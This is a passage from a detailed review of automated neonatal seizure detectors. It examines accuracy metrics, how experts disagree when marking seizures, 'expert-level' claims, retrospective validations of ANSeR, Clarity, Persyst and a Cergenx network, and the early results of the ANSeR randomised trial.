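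In the simulation the output is only yes or no, so the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a single point. The area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9. It stays at 0.9 however rare seizures become, because sensitivity is calculated only from EEG with seizures and specificity only from EEG without them. With ten times as much seizure-free EEG, the detector gives ten times as many false flags and correct all-clears, so the specificity does not change.

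The area has another weakness for anyone who sees only a light, because it combines the results at every threshold and a light uses only one. When Tapani and colleagues moved their detector from its original recordings to the 28 new infants, the median area fell only from 0.986 to 0.960, a change that could be due to chance, and they concluded that the detector generalised. However, at the threshold the detector used, median sensitivity fell from 78% to 61%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

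As an alternative, Kljajic and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP (true positives) is the number of seizure seconds the detector flags, FN (false negatives) the number it misses, FP (false positives) the number of ordinary seconds it wrongly flags, and TN (true negatives) the number it correctly leaves alone. The result is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the detector does no better than chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. For the 50-to-1 recording,

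MCC = (90 × 4,500 − 500 × 10) / √(590 × 100 × 5,000 × 4,510) ≈ 0.35

With equal amounts of seizure and ordinary EEG, the same detector scores 0.80. For a light stuck on green, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers by convention count as 0, so the stuck light correctly scores lower than the working one.

The coefficient depends on how rare seizures are, so it is hard to compare between studies. The same detector could score 0.68 on recordings like Helsinki's and 0.35 on recordings like Cork's. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on how rare seizures are, so developers can reasonably use it to compare how well two networks separate seizures from everything else. But clinicians can't use it to work out how often a red signal is correct.

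The Matthews coefficient also doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. Suppose a second detector flags only 20 of the 100 seizure seconds but wrongly flags just 12 of the 5,000 others. Its coefficient is also 0.35, even though it misses most of the seizure time and is right more often than not when it turns red, whereas the first detector finds nearly all the seizure time but is usually wrong when it turns red. A hospital choosing between them would need to see the four separate percentages. Kljajic and colleagues accept this and note that a missed seizure may matter more than a false alarm.

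### Counting seizures instead of seconds

Clinicians tend to think in terms of seizures and alarms, so many studies report the share of seizures detected and the number of false detections per hour. A seizure usually counts as detected if the detector's alarm overlaps with it at all.

Counting false detections per hour can make a useless device look good. A device that turns red when someone switches it on, and never changes, finds 100% of seizures, and its one endless alarm counts as a single false detection. That is one per hour in a one-hour recording, but only about 0.02 per hour in a 48-hour recording. In *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, Stevenson, Clancy and colleagues (2015) had three experts mark the same recordings and found about 0.14 disagreements per hour over whether there was a seizure at all, which is higher than the device's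 rate in the 48-hour recording.

Ordinary design choices can also improve both event-based figures without making the detector any better at recognising seizures. For example, some detectors add a collar of extra time to each detection, which makes an alarm more likely to overlap a seizure and can merge several false alarms into one. Both figures also ignore duration. A ten-minute false alarm counts the same as a ten-second one, and a detected seizure counts the same whether it lasts 12 seconds or half an hour.

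Event counts can also exaggerate how much a detector over-detects. The Helsinki SVM marked 2,313 seizures in the 28 infants in whom the experts agreed on 1,362. Most of the extra detections came from the software splitting one long seizure into several short ones, but a considerable share were in EEG that the experts considered free of seizures.

The field has known about these problems since at least 2011, when *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors* warned that event-based figures alone can mislead and called for several measures and a fixed testing protocol. It also noted that without a standard, each new method appears to be the best so far, and developers cannot tell which earlier ideas were worth keeping.

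Kljajic and colleagues recommend reporting event counts only after a detector has performed acceptably second by second. That order seems right. The number of alarms matters because a nurse has to respond to them, but it means little until it is clear how much of the EEG they flag is seizure.

They also recommend comparing seizure burden hour by hour, since doctors use burden to guide treatment. In their simulation, both the Matthews coefficient and the correlation between estimated and true hourly burden fell as seizures became rarer. For the Helsinki SVM, the correlation with the experts' agreed markings was 0.89, compared with 0.95 between the two experts. A correct total burden is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a detector that misses ten minutes of real seizure and flags ten minutes of hiccups as seizure still gets the total right.

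### No answer key

All these measures compare the detector's output with a correct answer. But no test independent of the EEG can confirm an electrographic seizure, so experts' reading of the EEG serves as the reference.

The best-known public test set comes from Helsinki University Hospital. *A dataset of neonatal EEG recordings with seizure annotations* (Stevenson, Tapani and colleagues, 2019) describes its recordings from 79 newborns, which have a median length of 74 minutes. Three experts, each with more than ten years' experience of newborn EEG, marked the start and end of every seizure without seeing the others' markings, the baby's history or any video. They agreed that 39 babies had seizures and 22 had none, but disagreed about the other 18, nearly a quarter of the group.

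The number of infants counted as having seizures depends on how agreement is defined. *A deep learning framework for epileptic seizure detection* lists 40 infants in whom all three experts marked a seizure, rather than 39. The extra infant may be one in whom each expert marked a seizure, but all three never marked the same one.

Experts agreed more often in the 2015 study by Stevenson and colleagues than in Helsinki. Three experts who had trained in different countries reviewed 4,066 hours of EEG from 70 infants in Cork and London. All three found seizures in 33 infants and no seizures in 28, and they disagreed about the other nine. The much longer recordings may explain part of the difference from Helsinki, since a baby monitored for two days has more chances to have an unmistakable seizure.

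In seven of the nine infants the experts disagreed about, only one expert saw any seizure, and that expert marked less than five minutes in the whole recording. Most of the disputed activity was in a single channel. Experts were more likely to disagree about seizures shorter than 30 seconds, which give the waves little time to evolve. When the researchers reclassified those short events as "no seizure", the number of seizures fell by 11%, but the median infant lost only 0.8 minutes of seizure burden. The experts agreed more closely on total burden than on anything else the researchers compared.

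Short seizures and seizures in one small area are also the ones that detectors tend to miss. So the software is weakest, and the reference least certain, in the cases where a clinician would most like a second opinion.

Researchers usually express agreement as kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance matters a great deal when seizures are rare. If two people each marked a random 2% of seconds as seizure, they would still agree on about 96% of all seconds, because both would leave most of the recording unmarked, but their kappa would be zero. When seizures are this rare, a kappa of 0.80 corresponds to agreement on about 99.2% of seconds.

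Kappa was 0.77 in the Helsinki set. Kljajic and colleagues report 0.80 for their Cork set of 51 infants, which seems to come from the same project as the set of 70, where kappa was 0.83. These values are high for a judgement made by eye. But the experts still disagreed at times, so even flawless software could not agree perfectly with all of them.

### Whose markings count

To calculate sensitivity, researchers have to combine three experts' markings into one set. They can use unanimous labels, which keep only the seconds on which all three experts agree, or majority labels, which keep every second and use the answer that at least two experts gave. The experts can also review their disagreements together, but few groups do this because it takes so much work.

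Unanimous labels are the most trustworthy, but testing only on them leaves out the hard cases. In the Cork set, all three experts marked seizure in 1.4% of seconds, and none did in 97.4%. They disagreed on the remaining 1.2%, which is almost half of the 2.6% that at least one expert marked as seizure. The proportion in Helsinki is about the same. Testing a detector only on unanimous labels excludes this disputed time, so its published sensitivity will probably be higher than a ward could expect.

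The Helsinki experts all agreed on whether an infant had seizures for 61 of the 79 infants. If only those infants are counted, a detector can score perfectly however it classifies the other 18. Gómez-Quintana and colleagues included all 79 by using the majority label, and counted 47 infants with seizures and 32 without. This gives the 18 disputed infants definite labels, but doesn't make the experts any more certain about them. If the software agrees with the one expert who was outvoted, it counts as wrong.

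Adding experts does not solve the problem. Kljajic and colleagues simulated panels of 3 to 15 experts with the same level of agreement (kappa). Under the unanimous rule, larger panels discarded more data, because one dissenter is enough to exclude it. Under the majority rule, the winning side made up a smaller share of the panel on average as panels grew. They advise researchers to always report how much data they discarded.

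### Swapping the software for an expert

When experts disagree, it is fairer to judge the software by whether its results differ from their readings any more than those readings differ from one another. Several groups have called their detectors "expert-level" on this basis, but they used different tests. Kljajic and colleagues compared nine tests.

The test they favour replaces each expert in turn with the software and measures how much kappa changes on average. Suppose three experts have a kappa of 0.77. The researchers replace the first expert's markings with the software's and recalculate kappa, then restore the first expert's markings and repeat the process for the second and third experts. If the three new values are 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68, their average is 0.70, so the software has changed kappa by −0.07.

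To allow for chance, they repeat this on many random resamples of the data and take a pessimistic value, the one that 95% of the resamples exceed. The software passes if this value is above a margin. They set the margin by resampling the experts' own kappa and measuring how far it drops below its average in the worst 2.5% of resamples. The margin therefore reflects only how precisely agreement among the experts can be estimated from the data. Nobody has checked that a loss of that size would be harmless to babies.

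Other versions of the substitution test differ in how many experts the software has to match. The most lenient version requires it to match only one. To find out which version is best at passing accurate raters and failing the rest, the researchers simulated 116 groups of 30 raters, each with 1 to 29 accurate "experts". The other raters marked too much, marked too little or made errors in no particular direction.

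The scoring gave more weight to groups with many experts. On this scale, a test that passed everybody would score 0.656. The favoured test scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The lenient test, which required the software to match only one rater, was almost useless. It scored about 0.66, roughly the same as passing everybody, because software could pass by matching the least accurate rater in the group. Requiring the software to match all the raters was too strict and failed many real experts.

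The choice of agreement measure also mattered. Some researchers replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, which is designed to avoid low values when one answer is very common. When there was more than about 10 times as much seizure-free EEG as seizure, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even if the two raters never agreed on a second of seizure. The favoured test scored 0.99 with AC1 when seizures were common, but only 0.80 to 0.85 when they were rare.

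The commercial interest matters most here because the top-ranked test is the one that Hogan and colleagues had already used to call CergenX's own network expert-level. None of the other expert-level claims that the paper discusses relied on it. The argument against the lenient test holds regardless of who makes it, because matching the weakest of several experts proves little. The ranking of the more reasonable tests is less certain, and a group with no product to sell should repeat the comparison.

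### A detector that passed one test and failed another

Kljajic and colleagues also tested their methods on a real detector, an SVM, which was the only newborn detector they could find with public code and trained models that fitted the Helsinki set. Other researchers had called it "non-inferior" to human experts, but it failed the stricter substitution test, scoring −0.176 against a margin of −0.077. Its Matthews coefficient and sensitivity were moderate, and much less impressive than its area under the ROC curve.

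The paper does not name the study behind the earlier claim. The validation by Tapani and colleagues is a likely source, and even if it isn't, it shows how such a claim can arise. They compared the agreement between two experts with the agreement between the software and an expert. If the confidence interval for the difference included zero, they counted the software as non-inferior.

The original detector failed when tested on the full set of 28 infants. Its kappa was 0.59 with one expert and 0.70 with the other, compared with 0.79 between the experts. The researchers then retrained it with EEG from ten of the infants and tested it on the other 18. The gap between the experts' agreement with each other and the detector's agreement with them was 0.077 (interval −0.002 to 0.232), and they called the retrained version non-inferior. (The gap's similarity to the margin of −0.077 is a coincidence.)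 The original version was inferior on the same 18 infants, with a gap of 0.084 (interval 0.003 to 0.226).

The two versions are almost equally far from the experts, and one passed because its interval crossed zero by 0.002. An interval that includes zero shows only that the study could not rule out equality. This study could not rule out a gap of 0.232 either, which would be a large shortfall. Such a rule makes it easier to pass with a smaller study, because fewer infants give a wider interval. A proper non-inferiority test makes it harder, because it fixes the largest acceptable gap in advance and requires the whole interval to stay within it.

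Tapani and colleagues plainly reported the original detector's failure and described the software as "approaching" human equivalence. A buyer who reads only "non-inferior" in a brochure would not learn either of these things.

### How far the simulations reach

The simulated markings treat every second as independent of the one before, but real seizures, and real errors such as those from breathing, span consecutive seconds. The simulations therefore cannot test event-based measures, and the researchers left those out. The criticism of event counts is based on their definitions, which are enough to prove that the loophole exists but not to show how much it has inflated published results.

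The simulated "non-experts" are also just inaccurate markings and do not represent nurses or junior doctors, so the finding that a test can distinguish them from experts does not show how people without EEG training read a trace. The simulations reproduced the broad pattern of agreement in both real datasets, though less closely for the disputed seconds in the Helsinki set. Only one real detector, an SVM, was tested, so the results may not hold for others.

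The calculation for rare seizures does not depend on any of these assumptions. It follows from the definitions of the accuracy measures and would hold for any detector with the same sensitivity and specificity.

### What a study should report

Kljajic and colleagues end with five recommendations for anyone who publishes results for a seizure detector:

1. Give at least one measure that takes account of all four kinds of right and wrong answer, such as the Matthews coefficient.
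2. Give sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values.
3. Compare the detector's seizure burden with the experts', hour by hour, and give the burden itself in minutes per hour.
4. Use the average substitution test for any comparison with experts.
5. Calculate everything on recordings that played no part in developing the detector.

The second item is the most useful to a clinician who sees only a light, but predictive values apply to a hospital only if seizures are about as common there as in the test recordings. The Helsinki recordings don't meet this condition for routine monitoring, because doctors requested them when they already suspected seizures. Infants with seizures are somewhat overrepresented even in the long recordings from Cork and London, because Stevenson and colleagues included all 35 infants with seizures from a group of 107, but only 35 of the 72 without.

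A hospital can correct for this by redoing the calculation for red and green with its own numbers. It needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the device uses, and a rough estimate of how much seizure activity its own babies have. As Kljajic and colleagues acknowledge, no accuracy measure can determine how many false alarms a ward should accept.

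## How detectors perform on recorded EEG

To calculate how often a red light will be right, a hospital can take the detector's sensitivity and specificity from retrospective tests, in which researchers run the software on stored EEG and compare its output with the seizures that experts marked. The most convincing tests use held-out recordings, which come from babies whose EEG was not used to build the software. Even so, published detection rates range from a third to about nine-tenths. Some of that range is due to the software, but much of it depends on which babies the researchers chose and what they counted as a success.

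### ANSeR at four thresholds

Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates*, tested ANSeR, the Cork detector built on 55 hand-made features, on 4,060 hours of EEG from 70 newborns in Cork and London. They knew of no larger test of a newborn seizure detector. Half the babies had seizures, 2,061 in total. The researchers belong to the group that developed ANSeR, but they tested it on recordings that were not used to train it. They left the recordings unedited, so interference from loose electrodes, sweat and handling remained. One of the researchers marked the seizures, and a colleague who re-marked 15 of the recordings agreed closely (kappa 0.85).

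| Threshold | Seizures detected | False detections per hour | One false alarm about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 0.04 | 25 hours |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 0.12 | 8 hours |
| 0.3 | 75.0% | 0.36 | 3 hours |
| 0.2 | about 85% | 1.20 | 50 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised detection by 22 percentage points and multiplied false alarms by nine. Lowering it further to 0.2 raised detection by about 10 more points and more than tripled false alarms. These figures are medians, and results varied widely between babies. The area under the ROC curve was 0.999 for one baby and 0.684 for another, and two babies had far more false alarms than the rest because of breathing and pulse artefacts.

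Even 0.04 false alarms per hour adds up to about two over the median recording of 52 hours. At a threshold of 0.5, ANSeR reported at least one seizure in 54 of the 70 babies. Only 35 had any, so at least 19 of the 35 seizure-free babies had a false alarm. At 0.4, at least 29 did. A yes/no result for the whole recording would therefore have been nearly worthless at these settings. A threshold of 0.8 was best for deciding whether a baby had seizures at all, and was correct for 30 of the 35 babies with seizures and 31 of the 35 without. But a threshold that high misses many more individual seizures, so no single setting is best both for finding individual seizures and for deciding whether a baby had any.

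Mathieson and colleagues considered thresholds from 0.5 to 0.3 clinically acceptable. They assumed that users would want at least half of all seizures detected and would accept at most one false alarm every two hours.

### A much larger network on unseen babies

The network that Hogan and colleagues built at Cergenx was trained on far more EEG. The 202 training babies included 73 healthy ones from the postnatal ward, so the data also contained plenty of ordinary EEG. To measure the effect of the extra data, the researchers trained a medium-sized version on increasing amounts of it and tested each trained network on 41 babies not used in training. Agreement with the experts was still improving when they reached the full training set, which was more than 20 times the size of the nearest published one.

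They then fixed the design, retrained the network on all 202 babies and tested it on two held-out sets, one from the same Cork hospital and the other the public set from Helsinki. The table gives the results for the largest version of the network, from their 2024 preprint.

| | Cork | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 51 | 79 |
| Hours of EEG | 2,548 | 112 |
| Sensitivity (share of seizure time) | 88.9% | 72.9% |
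| Specificity | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Red is right | 62.0% | 84.9% |
| Green is right | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| False detections per hour | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.996 | 0.982 |

The network had higher sensitivity and specificity in Cork, but its red light was correct less often there because seizures filled a much smaller share of the long Cork recordings. Even with a specificity of 99.2%, there was no seizure for more than a third of the time the light was red. All these percentages exclude the seconds on which the three experts disagreed.

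The network looks better than its predecessors. In the 39 Helsinki infants with seizures, it raised 0.34 false alarms per hour, compared with 0.86 for the Helsinki SVM and 1.00 for the Cork SVM. A network from another group agreed with the experts more closely (kappa 0.88, against 0.80), but its developers had probably trained it on other babies from the same Helsinki set.

The claim that the network performs at expert level is harder to accept. In the substitution test, kappa fell by an average of 0.094 in Cork (the confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.189 to a rise of 0.005) and by 0.082 in Helsinki (from a fall of 0.156 to a rise of 0.002). Hogan and colleagues counted the network as equivalent to an expert because both intervals included zero. The retrained Helsinki SVM had narrowly passed the same kind of rule. The average fall in Helsinki is larger than the 0.077 that Kljajic and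 colleagues later set as their limit, so the network would fail their stricter test if both groups calculated kappa in the same way.

Some newer papers report almost perfect scores. *Neonatal Seizure Detection Based on Spatiotemporal Feature Decoupling and Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a network with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998 on a curated dataset. The paper acknowledges that the network was tested only on a controlled group of babies and still needs testing on varied recordings from several hospitals. When scores are this high, networks with nearly equal scores can also differ greatly in false alarms. On the Helsinki recordings, the smallest network from Hogan and colleagues scored 0.980 and the largest 0.982, but the largest had about a tenth as many false detections per hour.

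### Clarity and the alerts that were wrong

Ceribell's Clarity for Neonates and Infants is cleared for sale in the United States. It classifies each 10-second piece of EEG, adds up the seizure time over the previous five minutes, and raises an alert when the total reaches a level the user sets. Anand, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a New Algorithm for Automated Seizure Detection*, tested it on 539 recordings from three hospitals, totalling 3,849 hours. At least two paediatric neurologists marked each recording, and the study used the majority view. Ceribell paid for the study and employs five of its twelve authors.

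With the alert set at 75 seconds, sensitivity was 91%, specificity 84% and negative predictive value 99%. At 150 seconds, they were 87%, 88% and 99%. Each figure is a percentage of recordings. The researchers did not give a positive predictive value, but one can be estimated.

Seizures occurred in 74 of the 539 recordings, but a recording counted as positive only if it contained at least 75 seconds of seizure within a five-minute period. There were probably fewer than 74 positives, because a recording whose only seizure lasted 40 seconds, for example, counted as negative. If all 74 had been positive, Clarity would have correctly flagged 67 of them (91%) and wrongly flagged 74 of the other 465 (16%), so about 47% of flagged recordings would have been true positives.

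The reported negative predictive value of 99% narrows the possible number of positives. If 74 recordings had been truly positive, Clarity would have missed about 7 and correctly cleared about 391, giving a value of 98.3%, which rounds to 98%. Allowing for rounding, there must have been between about 23 and 70 positives, which puts the positive predictive value between about 20% and 47%. At the 150-second setting, the same reasoning gives at most about 45%. So at either setting, more than half of the flagged recordings contained less seizure than the alert implied, though some may have contained shorter seizures that a doctor would still want to know about.

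The all-clear is more useful because it lowered the chance that a recording was positive from as much as 13% to about 1%.

*Validation of a New AI Seizure Detection Algorithm* (2025), a later preprint on the same software, covers 756 recordings, half of them shorter than three hours. Clarity detected 75–83% of the 568 individual seizures and 89–94% of the recordings that contained seizures. Only 75 recordings contained any, so seizures were rarer than in the smaller set. If Clarity had the sensitivity and specificity here that Anand and colleagues found at 75 seconds, at most 39% of the recordings it flagged would contain seizures.

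Ceribell's summary for the US Food and Drug Administration, republished by Innolitics, gives results for 713 patients. Clarity detected 91% of the episodes in which seizures filled at least a tenth of the time, with one false alert about every five hours. When it alerted only to almost continuous seizures, it also detected 91% of them, with one false alert about every 17 hours. The 91% is higher than the preprint's 75–83% at least partly because it is based on periods with a substantial amount of seizure instead of every separate seizure.

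### Three detectors on the same babies

Detectors are hard to compare across studies when each study uses different babies and a different definition of success. Keene, Abend and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection*, ran three detectors on the same 3,402 hours of recordings from 34 term newborns with suspected brain injury. One specialist marked 1,247 seizures in these recordings. Two of the researchers had helped to develop the Helsinki SVM. The researchers named only one of the three detectors, a commercial product called Persyst 15.

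| Detector | Seizures detected (median) | Middle half of infants | False detections per day (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, hand-made features plus a network | 69% | 51–90% | 87 |
| Persyst 15 | 59% | 33–79% | 2.5 |
| Unnamed, deep learning on raw EEG | 33% | 15–62% | 5.2 |

The detector that found the most seizures raised a false alarm about every 17 minutes, which would be intolerable on a ward. Persyst raised one about every ten hours but missed two-fifths of the seizures in the median infant. The third detector missed more seizures than Persyst and raised more false alarms. A hospital could easily have bought any of the three because it was labelled "AI seizure detection", so the differences between them matter at least as much as the best result.

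The results look much better when counted by infant, because every detector identified at least 90% of the infants with seizures. But every detector also raised at least one false alarm per infant without seizures. There were only four such infants, and the recordings typically lasted 100 hours, but a yes/no result for the whole recording would have been little use here too.

Persyst does much better in short clips. Duckworth, Motan and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Persyst Automated Seizure Detector in the Neonatal Population*, tested a research version of its newborn detector at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. They took one hour of EEG from each of 49 newborns with seizures and 49 without, and recorded the highest seizure probability the detector gave in each hour. At a threshold of 0.6, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 98%, so the detector missed ten of the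 babies with seizures and wrongly flagged one of the others. At 0.4, sensitivity was 84% and specificity 94%.

The task was easier than monitoring on a ward because the clips from babies with seizures started within ten minutes of the first seizure, and the researchers excluded two babies whose original EEG reports were unclear. Half the clips contained seizures, but only 19% of the eligible babies had any. At the 19% rate, about 90% of the hours flagged at 0.6 would contain seizures, compared with 98% in the study.

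There were no false positives at probabilities above 0.8, and Duckworth and colleagues suggest starting anti-seizure drugs above that threshold. The evidence for this rule is thin, though a unit without EEG expertise would find it attractive. Finding no false positives in 49 one-hour clips is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, or one every 17 hours. At that rate, a baby monitored for three days could receive an unneeded drug several times. The rule would also leave about a third of babies with seizures untreated, since sensitivity at 0.8 was only 65%.

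### Short, weak and local seizures

Detectors are more likely to miss seizures that are short, reach few EEG channels or have an irregular rhythm. The network from Hogan and colleagues detected every seizure longer than five minutes in both sets of recordings held back for testing, and most of those it missed lasted less than 30 seconds. In their study of ANSeR's errors in 20 babies, Mathieson and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a seizure affected detection when the others stayed the same. At a threshold of 0.5, each extra second of seizure raised the odds of detection by about 2%, and each extra channel it reached raised them by 46%. The odds of detection were about four times as high for a highly rhythmic seizure as for an irregular one.

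Mathieson and colleagues describe the seizures ANSeR misses as arguably less clinically relevant. That is reasonable for a baby who also has long seizures, because the alarm will sound for those and the short ones add little to the total burden, but not for a baby whose only seizures are hard to detect. In the 70-infant validation, ANSeR missed all four of one baby's seizures at a threshold of 0.5. The example the researchers show lasted 30 seconds. ANSeR also missed another baby's only seizure, which was irregular and lasted two minutes. A coloured light set at 0.5 would have stayed green through every seizure these two babies had. In a third baby, whose seizures were weak, ANSeR detected 31 of 55.

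### Artefacts that a higher threshold does not remove

Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but how much depends on what is causing them. In the 20-baby study, raising ANSeR's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cut false alarms from sweat from 160 to 14, because sweat produces slow, uneven waves with middling scores. False alarms from breathing fell only from 278 to 221, so their share of all false alarms rose from about a third to nearly two-thirds.

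These figures predate the Cork group's adjustment for long runs of artefact, so the current figures should be lower. The pattern probably still holds, so a false alarm at a high threshold is likely to be convincing. Mathieson and colleagues suggest teaching staff to recognise common artefacts on the EEG, but that would not help anyone who sees only an indicator light.

### Babies born early

Most of the evidence comes from babies born at term. Mathieson, Hogan, Keene and their colleagues all tested only term newborns. Preterm EEG looks different, and developers have far less expert-marked preterm EEG to train on.

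Clarity is the main exception. Anand and colleagues included 127 recordings from babies who had not yet reached 37 weeks, counted from the mother's last period. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91 for these babies and 0.96 for term newborns and older infants. This means that if you pick one stretch of seizure and one stretch of ordinary EEG at random, the software gives the ordinary stretch the higher seizure score about 9% of the time in the preterm babies and 4% of the time in the others.

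The later preprint on Clarity reports equivalent performance in preterm newborns, term newborns and infants. It has 167 preterm recordings, but across all ages it has only one more recording with seizures than the earlier study (75 against 74). If the larger set includes the smaller one, at most one of the added preterm recordings has seizures. The added recordings could show that Clarity rarely raises false alarms in preterm babies, but they give little evidence that it detects seizures as well in preterm babies as in older ones. Until there is a larger test, it is safer for a unit to assume that a detector is somewhat less accurate in preterm babies.

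### Fewer electrodes

Using nine electrodes instead of a full set seems to make little difference. Mathieson and colleagues cite a comparison in which the smaller set still showed 96.8% of seizures. Hogan and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer channels by deleting parts of their network's output on the 18-channel Helsinki recordings. Losing half the channels lowered the Matthews coefficient by 7%, and losing a quarter of the data from 17 of the 18 channels lowered it by 3%.

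In this simulation, a lost channel went silent, whereas a loose electrode on a ward may produce rhythmic noise. The simulation shows that the network can work without some of its channels, but not that it can still work when a channel is noisy.

Detecting seizures is harder with a single channel. When Hogan and colleagues scored each channel separately in the 41 babies they had set aside, the network detected only 51.5% of the seizure time in a channel. With eight channels, the network may miss a seizure in one channel but still detect it in another, which is impossible on a one-channel tablet. Persyst can also run on two channels, but Duckworth and colleagues warn that this will usually mean more missed seizures and more false alarms.

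One recent result is more encouraging. In *Validation of an automated seizure detection procedure for multi channel neonatal EEG*, Micheli, Thelen and De Vos adapted a published detector to recordings with fewer channels and found strong agreement with experts for most patients. But a nurse has no way to tell whether the baby in front of her is an exception.

### New hospitals and older babies

Detectors tend to do worse on recordings their developers had not seen. Mathieson and colleagues describe an earlier detector that found 85% of seizures in its first published test and 66% in a later one, with about the same rate of false alarms. The Helsinki SVM also found a smaller share of seizures when Tapani and colleagues tested it on new infants. But ANSeR did about as well on 70 babies whose recordings were not used to develop it as in its earlier tests, though many of those babies came from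 the hospital where it was developed.

Increasing the network's size improved performance less on the Helsinki recordings, which Hogan and colleagues linked to the babies who had their EEG at least a week after birth, almost half of the group. For these babies, performance peaked with the medium-sized network and fell as size increased further. Oxygen loss or stroke affected 92% of the younger babies but only 32% of the older ones, so the cause of the seizures may matter more than age. Infections and recovery from heart surgery were more common in the older babies, and the network's training data included fewer examples of either.

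For the largest network, the best threshold on the Helsinki recordings was about 0.3, not the standard 0.5. A light with a fixed threshold of 0.5 at a hospital like Helsinki's would have missed seizures that the network had scored quite highly. Duckworth and colleagues found something similar with Persyst, where a threshold of 0.8 gave 65% sensitivity in their newborns with the newborn version, compared with 78% in an earlier study of adults with the standard version. They also needed four different settings to fit the ways their hospital had placed its electrodes, and they conclude that each hospital should test and adjust the software on its own patients before using it.

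The advice to test locally is good, but a test requires someone who can mark seizures on EEG. The hospitals that most need a detector are the least able to check whether its threshold suits their babies. They could send a sample of recordings to a specialist centre, which would take much less expert time than continuous cover.

### What happens when somebody is watching

In all these tests the software ran on stored EEG, and no nurse or doctor acted on the output. Mathieson and colleagues came closest to a clinical question when they compared ANSeR's output with the drugs doctors had given in the 70-infant cohort. Doctors gave 78 doses while the EEG was running. A seizure had occurred in the 90 minutes before 53 of them, but not before the other 25. At a threshold of 0.5, ANSeR had flagged a seizure before 45 of the 53 doses and before 6 of the 25. From these figures, the researchers estimated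 that the detector could cut the doses given without a recent seizure by 76%, but would not support 15% of the doses given after one.

The estimate assumes that doctors would give a drug whenever ANSeR flagged a seizure and withhold it otherwise. It also depends on why they gave the 25 doses. The researchers suspect that most were late treatment for real seizures found on periodic review of the EEG. They identified only one dose given for suspicious movements with no seizure on the EEG. An alarm might therefore have led mainly to earlier treatment rather than fewer doses. Stored recordings can't show whether anyone would have responded to the alarm.

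The timing of a detector's output can also differ between a stored recording and a live screen. Persyst may revise its seizure probability for several minutes as more EEG arrives, so a later analysis can use information that was not available at the time. Clarity's notifications can appear several minutes after a seizure begins. A seizure that counts as detected in a test on recorded EEG may therefore be over before a nurse sees the alert.

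Mathieson and colleagues expected a clinician to check the EEG as well, rather than rely on ANSeR alone to decide whether a baby was having a seizure. They hoped that the clinician and the software together would do better than the software alone. A nurse who can't check the EEG might still improve on the software, for example by noticing that someone was patting the baby when the light turned red. But the nurse might also do worse than the software, by starting to ignore the alarm after several false ones in a shift.

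## What randomised trials at the cot side found

To learn how staff respond to a detector, researchers have to use it with some babies and not others, and compare the results. Pavel and colleagues did this between February 2015 and February 2017 in eight intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In early 2024, Spagnoli and Pisani knew of no other published multicentre randomised trial of a newborn seizure detector, and none appears to have reported results since. Pavel and colleagues' trial tested the Cork group's ANSeR, which uses an older kind of machine learning than the deep networks that followed.

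### How the trial worked

The babies were between 36 and 44 weeks, counted from the mother's last period, and needed EEG monitoring because doctors suspected seizures or thought them likely. The researchers randomly assigned 132 babies to monitoring with ANSeR and 132 to monitoring without it. They excluded six from the analysis, leaving groups of 128 and 130.

Staff in both groups could see the full EEG and the aEEG beside the cot. The ANSeR group also had the software's probability trend, its red marker on the aEEG and its alarm. The researchers set the alarm threshold at 0.5 to keep false alarms rare. According to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen, the software gives no diagnostic conclusion, so staff still had to decide whether the baby was having a seizure. The UK Health Research Authority's summary, *The ANSeR Clinical Investigation*, confirms that treatment in both groups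 followed each hospital's usual practice.

Every hour, staff recorded on a form whether they had recognised any seizure, from the baby's movements or from the EEG, because the researchers thought it unrealistic to ask a busy unit to log every ten-second event. They expected some forms to be incomplete, so they counted a seizure hour as recognised if staff had marked the form or given an anti-seizure drug in that hour or the next. A baby counted as identified if staff had marked at least one hour or given at least one therapeutic dose at any time.

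Two neurophysiologists who did not know which group a baby was in later marked the seizures on each recording independently. A seizure counted only if their markings overlapped by at least 30 seconds. This rule left out the short events on which experts often disagree, but a doctor who correctly spotted a 20-second seizure could be counted as wrong.

Staff knew which babies had ANSeR, and an alarm may have reminded nurses to fill in the form, so better record-keeping could look like better recognition of seizures. Each unit also cared for babies in both groups. If staff learned something about EEG from watching the trend, they could have applied it to babies without ANSeR, which would hide some of the benefit.

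### Which babies had seizures

| | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures | 32 | 38 | |
| Identified by staff | 26 | 34 | |
| Missed by staff | 6 | 4 | |
| Babies without seizures | 96 | 92 | |
| Wrongly flagged by staff | 15 | 10 | |
| Sensitivity | 81.3% | 89.5% | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Specificity | 84.4% | 89.1% | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
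| Flagged babies who had no seizures | 36.6% | 22.7% | 13.9 (−5.2 to 32.7) |

Staff did somewhat worse with ANSeR on all three percentages, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The groups were so small that one baby could change the sensitivity by about three percentage points. The interval for sensitivity is wide enough that ANSeR could have caused staff to miss an extra quarter of the babies with seizures or helped them find about 8% more.

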